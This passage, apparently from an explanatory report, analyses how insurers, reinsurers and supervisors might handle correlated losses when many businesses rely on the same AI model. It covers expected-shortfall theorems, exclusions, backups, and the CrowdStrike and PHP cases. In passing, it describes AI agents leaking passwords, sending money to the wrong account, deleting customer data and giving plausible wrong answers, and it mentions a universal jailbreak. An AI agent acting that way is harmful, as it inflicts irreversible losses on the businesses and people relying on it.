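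Losses can also cost more when they happen at the same time. If 10,000 businesses need specialists to restore their data in the same week, each will probably pay more than it would have alone. Estimates based on claims from separate, ordinary incidents would therefore be too low for a year when a shared flaw causes the same damage at many businesses.

An insurer can respond by estimating the marginal distributions for the fleet it expects to have next year, including the higher costs of a shared failure. The comonotone total of those distributions is again an upper bound on ES. But estimating them requires a model of how deployments affect one another, and the method was attractive mainly because it didn't need one.

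### Harm that money cannot undo

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that AI agents have no analogue of capital at all. They give three reasons.

The harms that a fleet of agents can cause have no common unit. An agent may leak passwords, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no defensible way to convert one of these harms into another. The protections against them also can't replace each other the way dollars can. Human review and the ability to reverse an action reduce different harms, so spare capacity in one can't make up for a shortage in the other. Finally, capital works only if money can make good a loss afterward, and holding a reserve can't retrieve a leaked dataset.

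These objections have limited force for an insurer's solvency. A policy or a court assigns each covered harm a sum of money, however crudely, and the insurer needs enough capital to pay it. Insurers pay claims for deaths and lost limbs, which no payment reverses. One of Nagaraj and Lee's own examples of irreversible harm is a payment that nobody can recall, but an insurer can easily compensate a customer who loses $80,000 this way by paying the customer $80,000.

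The objections are much stronger when the aim is to keep the harm itself acceptably low. Holding more capital doesn't make a leak of medical records less likely, and the payout may not reach the patients if the policy covers only the hospital's costs.

Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.11 works out what does reduce irreversible harm across a fleet. It assumes:

- A common shock occurs with probability p, which is no larger than the tail 1 − τ that ES covers.
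- The shock can affect a fixed fraction g of the agents. When it occurs, each of these causes a harm of size θ with probability φ.
- At other times, and for all other agents, that probability has a lower value, φ₀.
- Prevention of strength c, between 0 and 1, removes that share of the increase from φ₀ to φ. An example would be taking away an agent's permission to send money abroad.
- Detection works only after the harm, so it doesn't change how often the harm occurs.

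Given whether the shock has occurred, the agents cause harm independently, so the law of large numbers applies. In a large fleet, the average harm is close to θφ₀ without the shock and to θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) with it. As in Theorem 2.4, all the shock years fit inside the tail and make up p/(1 − τ) of it. The ES per agent therefore approaches

θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) × p/(1 − τ).

The formula does not include fleet size or any measure of detection. For a given shock, only more prevention or a smaller exposed fraction reduces the second term.

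With θ = $100,000, φ₀ = 0.8%, φ = 1, g = 1, p = 0.2% and no prevention, the ES at 99.5% is $40,480 per agent, almost the same as for the fleet with the shared flaw. Moving half the agents to a model without the flaw lowers it to $20,640, as does blocking half the extra harm on every agent. Doing both lowers it to $10,720. For 10,000 agents, either measure alone would reduce the fleet's ES by about $200 million, so an insurer concerned only with capital would still have reason to pay for prevention.

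The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that detection can't help. In Nagaraj and Lee's single-agent simulation, reviewers look at risky actions before they take effect and block 90% of the harmful ones they examine. Enough review reduces the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 0.066% per session. A million sessions a year would still produce about 660 catastrophes, so Nagaraj and Lee are right that review isn't enough at that scale. But review does reduce irreversible harm if it comes before the action.

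Detecting a flaw after it first causes harm can also protect agents it hasn't yet reached. The theorem excludes this by holding g fixed. If a faulty update leads a fleet's agents to delete customers' data over two weeks, a provider that notices on the second day can save most of the data. But if an attacker copies every customer's data within an hour, the provider has no time to react, and the theorem's assumption is close to the truth.

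## How insurers and supervisors treat losses from a shared model

Insurers already cover businesses whose AI model invents a fact, leaks data or infringes a copyright. They are much less willing to cover the combined loss when one model fails at thousands of businesses in the same year. Leung and colleagues examined insurance products and found none that publicly offered this cover.

### Warnings from insurers and brokers

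On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a report on how AI failures could spread between companies. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the report's two mechanisms. Concentration means that many organizations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption can reach them all. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even if no provider has an outage.

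A fleet of copies of one model concentrates an insurer's risk. Losses are also correlated across customers who use different models, because those models' errors overlap considerably on benchmarks. An insurer that counted its customers by provider would detect the concentration but miss the correlation between customers of different providers.

The researchers sort AI risks into four zones, by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread:

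- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- failures with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once
- errors that are hard to explain, where it is unclear who is liable
- systemic failures whose scale and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance

A flawed update or a withdrawn model seems to belong in the second zone, though the GPT-4o update might have started in the third, before OpenAI knew what was wrong.

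The evidence consists of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The interviews show what worries a large insurer, but not how likely a shared flaw is or how many customers it would reach.

Brokers have given similar warnings. Visavadia (2026), in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, reports the broker Aon's concern about failures at major technology providers. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, describes a white paper on the systemic risk from flaws in widely used models. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, go further and argue, in a report covered by Asia Insurance Review, that loss histories and other standard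 tools for managing a portfolio become unreliable for systemic AI risk.

On its *Risk Management* pages, Chubb describes AI as multiplying existing risks, such as cyberattacks and crime, rather than creating entirely new categories of claims.

Brokers and AI insurers earn money from the risks they warn about, so insurers' contracts are probably better evidence of what insurers believe than these warnings are.

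### What policies cover and exclude

Most insured AI losses fall under policies that don't mention AI. If an accountant's policy covers negligent advice, it may pay whether the accountant or a model made the mistake. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An insurer with silent coverage has usually not charged for the risk, and it has no record of which customers use which model, so it can't tell how many of them use the same one.

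Some insurers have responded with exclusions. From January 2026, US insurers could add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes losses arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators had approved over 80% of such forms. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that three others, QBE, MSIG and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI. According to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*, Aon's AI risk report also found wording changes and selective products rather than a broad new class of cover.

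A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly names AI losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a different product, which backs a business's guarantee to its customers that a model will perform to a certain standard. Each guarantee has its own limit, the premium rises with usage, and regular reports could help Munich Re notice early if many guarantees start to fail together.

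Leung and colleagues found a public position on 461 combinations of AI threat and insurance product. About 53% were affirmative, 20% were exclusions, and the rest were silent. The law firm Fenwick, however, says insurers more commonly use exclusions to define the limits of AI coverage. Fenwick's account is probably closer to what an ordinary business encounters, because Leung and colleagues counted the advertised terms of products, not how many customers have them. AIUC's policy alone also accounts for 44 of the 243 affirmative entries.

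Businesses seem to want this cover. In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But we can't tell from the survey whether they would pay for protection against a shared flaw, which more than tripled the premium in the running example.

### Whether provider concentration is a new kind of risk

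Leung and colleagues argue that a failure at a model provider differs from the correlated losses insurers already know. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, whereas a model can start to hallucinate without an outside trigger, and its failures have no obvious scale of severity. They conclude that concentration fails two conditions for insurability in particular, that losses are independent and that customers will pay the premium.

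Their contrast works for a flawed update, but less well for another of their examples, a regulator pulling a model from the market. The withdrawal of Fable 5 had an outside cause, began on a known date, and lasted 19 days. An insurer could cover such an event with a policy that pays by the day, as it might for a port closure.

They also call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of customers keeps growing. That may be true for the economy, but an insurer cannot owe more than the sum of its policy limits, which is $1 billion for the 10,000 deployments in the running example.

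Trout and colleagues agree that dependence on a few providers is dangerous, but they give more weight to separate model families and backups with other providers, which limit the damage. Leung and colleagues also count backups as a remedy, provided the second provider really has the capacity. The two papers are not fully independent, because Leung and colleagues motivate their argument with remarks that Kevin Kalinich of Aon made to the *Financial Times*, and Kalinich is one of Trout's many coauthors. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which has an interest in AI risk being insurable.

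How much a backup helps depends on the failure:

| Failure | What a backup with another provider does |
|---|---|
| Outage or withdrawal of one provider's models | Prevents most of the loss, if the second model can do the work |
| Flawed update with obvious symptoms | Limits the loss once somebody notices |
| Plausible but wrong answers | Little, until somebody checks them |
| A question that most models get wrong | Little, because the second model often repeats the error |
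| Outage of a cloud that both providers use | Nothing |
| Attack on a tool or protocol that both models use | Nothing |
| A court ruling that makes all AI users liable | Nothing |
| Data already deleted or money already sent | Nothing |

Even in the first row, the backup may fail if thousands of businesses switch to it in the same hour. Trout and colleagues want standard rules for rerouting this demand, because developers now handle it as they see fit. They also note that model providers, unlike the large cloud companies, do not yet have a record of coping with such shocks.

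A backup model from the same provider helps with a flaw in one model's weights, but not with a server fault like Anthropic's in 2025 or an order against the whole company.

Trout et al. and Leung et al. both expect insurers to rely on exclusions and low limits for now. Trout et al. think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and build common catastrophe models, but Leung et al. expect pools and public backstops only after insurers have more experience of losses. Leung et al. say they would be proved wrong by a serious provider failure that caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

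### What each measure changes

Insurers and providers can limit losses from a shared flaw in several ways. Some reduce the damage, and others only change who pays for it. The example is again the 10,000 deployments, in a year when the flaw costs each of them $100,000, leaving aside their ordinary losses.

| Measure | Insurer pays | Others pay | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
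| $25,000 limit on model failures | $250 million | Customers, $750 million | $1,000 million |
| Exclusion of model failures | $0 | Customers, $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Reinsurance above $200 million | $200 million | Reinsurers, $800 million | $1,000 million |
| Customers spread evenly over four models | $250 million | $0 | $250 million |
| Staged update, stopped after a tenth of customers | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

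**Limits and exclusions** cap what the insurer pays for each deployment. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of an upstream model, including hallucinations. Read literally, this exclusion would remove the cover that AI insurers most often advertise. Insurers could instead exclude a hallucination only when it affects many policyholders, but then a customer wouldn't know whether a loss was covered until others had made claims.

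Such exclusions are also hard to apply because, without detailed logs, an insurer often can't tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. Trout and colleagues warn that the uncertainty would then just move from the contract to the claim.

What an insurer owes also depends on how the policy groups claims. Suppose an accounting firm's model repeats one mistake for 200 clients, who claim $50,000 each, and the firm's policy pays up to $1 million per claim after a $10,000 deductible. The insurer owes $8 million if these count as 200 separate claims, but only $1 million if they count as one. After the attacks of September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state whether similar errors from a single source, such as a bad dataset, count as one loss.

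**Accumulation limits and staged updates.** An accumulation limit caps how many deployments of one model an insurer will cover. In the table, spreading customers over four models cuts the loss from a flaw to a quarter, but if each model has its own 0.2% chance of a flaw, such losses happen about four times as often. The worst year is smaller, but the expected loss is the same. The total loss across customers and insurers falls only if customers change models. If the insurer turns 7,500 of them away and they keep using the same model, they lose just as much, and either they or another insurer must bear the loss.

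Releasing an update in stages can also lower the expected loss, because the provider may catch a flaw before most customers receive it. An insurer can't order a provider to do this, but it could charge lower premiums for models whose providers do. Staging would not help with a flaw that appears only after the rollout, or one that the first customers like and so don't report.

A reinsurer takes over part of an insurer's loss without making the loss smaller, but it may need less capital to cover that part because it also covers unrelated disasters such as earthquakes. Suppose ten insurers each face a different $1 billion disaster with a 0.2% yearly chance. At the 99.5% level, each has an expected shortfall (ES) of $400 million, or $4 billion in all. A reinsurer that covers all ten has an ES of only about $1.04 billion, because two disasters rarely occur in one year. This reduction depends on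 the disasters being unrelated. If the losses are ten insurers' shares of a loss from the same fleet, they occur together and the reinsurer's ES is the full $4 billion.

Catastrophe bonds pass the risk to investors, who lose their money if a stated event occurs. Leung and colleagues explain that none exists for AI because nobody has agreed on an event that tracks the losses. For example, a bond that paid out whenever a provider reversed an update would have paid after the GPT-4o episode, whether or not many businesses had lost money. It would pay nothing for a flaw that cost customers a great deal if the provider fixed it without reversing an update.

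OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already promise to cover certain customers' legal costs, mainly for copyright claims. These indemnities also shift losses to another company, but one that can prevent them, so broader promises might lead providers to update their models more carefully. Leung and colleagues doubt that providers would accept open-ended liability for everything their customers do.

Under a public backstop, the government pays for losses above some level. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could bear catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, and that governments would have to supply most of the cover beyond that. They cite terrorism insurance, which collapsed after September 2001, freezing large construction projects and grounding airlines until governments stepped in. Zurich also expects that especially large losses may need public-private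 schemes. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and rate a backstop highest for moral hazard. A business that expects the taxpayer to pay has less reason to keep a working backup, so Leung and colleagues would require customers and insurers to bear part of each loss.

### CrowdStrike and the PHP flaws

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of how large losses from a failure of ordinary software can be. A faulty update from the security company disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. Parametrix, a firm that insures and models cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, partly because policies had low limits and large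 deductibles. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

Insurers paid the claims from the CrowdStrike failure without a crisis in the cyber market. If CrowdStrike had been a model provider, this outcome would have counted against the thesis of Leung and colleagues. It is fairly good evidence that insurers can survive a shared failure of this size, and that they can do so because customers bear most of the loss.

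A CrowdStrike-style outage is more like the withdrawal of Fable 5 than like a model giving wrong advice. Everyone noticed the CrowdStrike outage immediately, and the damage mostly stopped once the machines ran again. Actuarial Review cites the academic Tom Johansmeyer's argument that cyber losses have a lower ceiling than other systemic losses because people can reverse them. In the same article, Jess Fung of the broker Guy Carpenter points out that some AI mishaps do irreparable harm. Johansmeyer's argument would hardly apply to a business whose agent had deleted its only copy of some records.

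The other case involved a shared weakness that did far less damage than people feared. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation. According to TechTarget's December review, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. An insurer might therefore have faced claims for lost business from companies that had not been attacked.

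CrowdStrike's update did damage as soon as it arrived, whereas the PHP flaws did damage only if an attacker reached a site before its owner installed the fix. A universal jailbreak would be more like the PHP flaws, so an insurer that assumed every exposed customer would lose money could overestimate its losses many times over. We can't infer from two cases how often a shared weakness becomes a shared loss, and attackers may be faster next time.

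### What supervisors have proposed

Supervisors have so far paid more attention to how financial firms use AI than to the AI risks that insurers cover. More than 20 US states had adopted a model bulletin on AI by spring 2026, but Leung and colleagues note that it deals with insurers' own use of AI. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to consider, before signing a technology contract for a critical function, whether they could easily replace the provider. The act does not cap how much of an insurer's business may depend on one model.

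Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, come closest to a supervisory case against such dependence. They argue that provider concentration, model uniformity, speed, excessive trust and difficulties in monitoring could amplify risks in the financial system. They recommend competition and consumer protection policies as well as changes to financial supervision. Their note draws on a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, but the views are their own. Nagaraj and Lee's theorems likewise do not represent the Federal Reserve's position.

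Trout and colleagues want supervisors to gather information first. They ask regulators and the Lloyd's insurance market to set a date for ending silent coverage and to track how much exposure depends on each provider. They also support a call by the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee for formal AI disaster scenarios, and think these should include estimates of one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year losses. Supervisors can't sensibly choose a cap until they know how much of the market depends on one model.

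International rules limit a bank's exposure to any one group of connected borrowers to 25% of its core capital. A similar rule could limit an insurer's exposure to one model. In the running example, spreading the fleet evenly over four models with independent flaws lowers its 99.5% ES from $408 million to about $260 million. If investors receive 6% a year on capital, this saves about $9 million annually.

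The saving depends on how good the other three models are. If their ordinary failure rate is 2% instead of 0.8%, the extra claims cost about $9 million a year and cancel the saving. The saving also shrinks if the models share flaws, as their overlapping errors suggest they might.

European capital rules, which use a 99.5% VaR, would discourage insurers from spreading their customers across several models. With the whole fleet on one model, the 0.2% chance of a flaw is below the VaR's 0.5% cutoff, so VaR stays under $11 million. With four models, the chance that at least one has a flaw is about 0.8%, which is above the cutoff, so VaR jumps to about $258 million. An insurer that wanted to hold as little capital as possible would put every customer on the same model. Supervisors who keep VaR would therefore need a separate limit on exposure to any one model.
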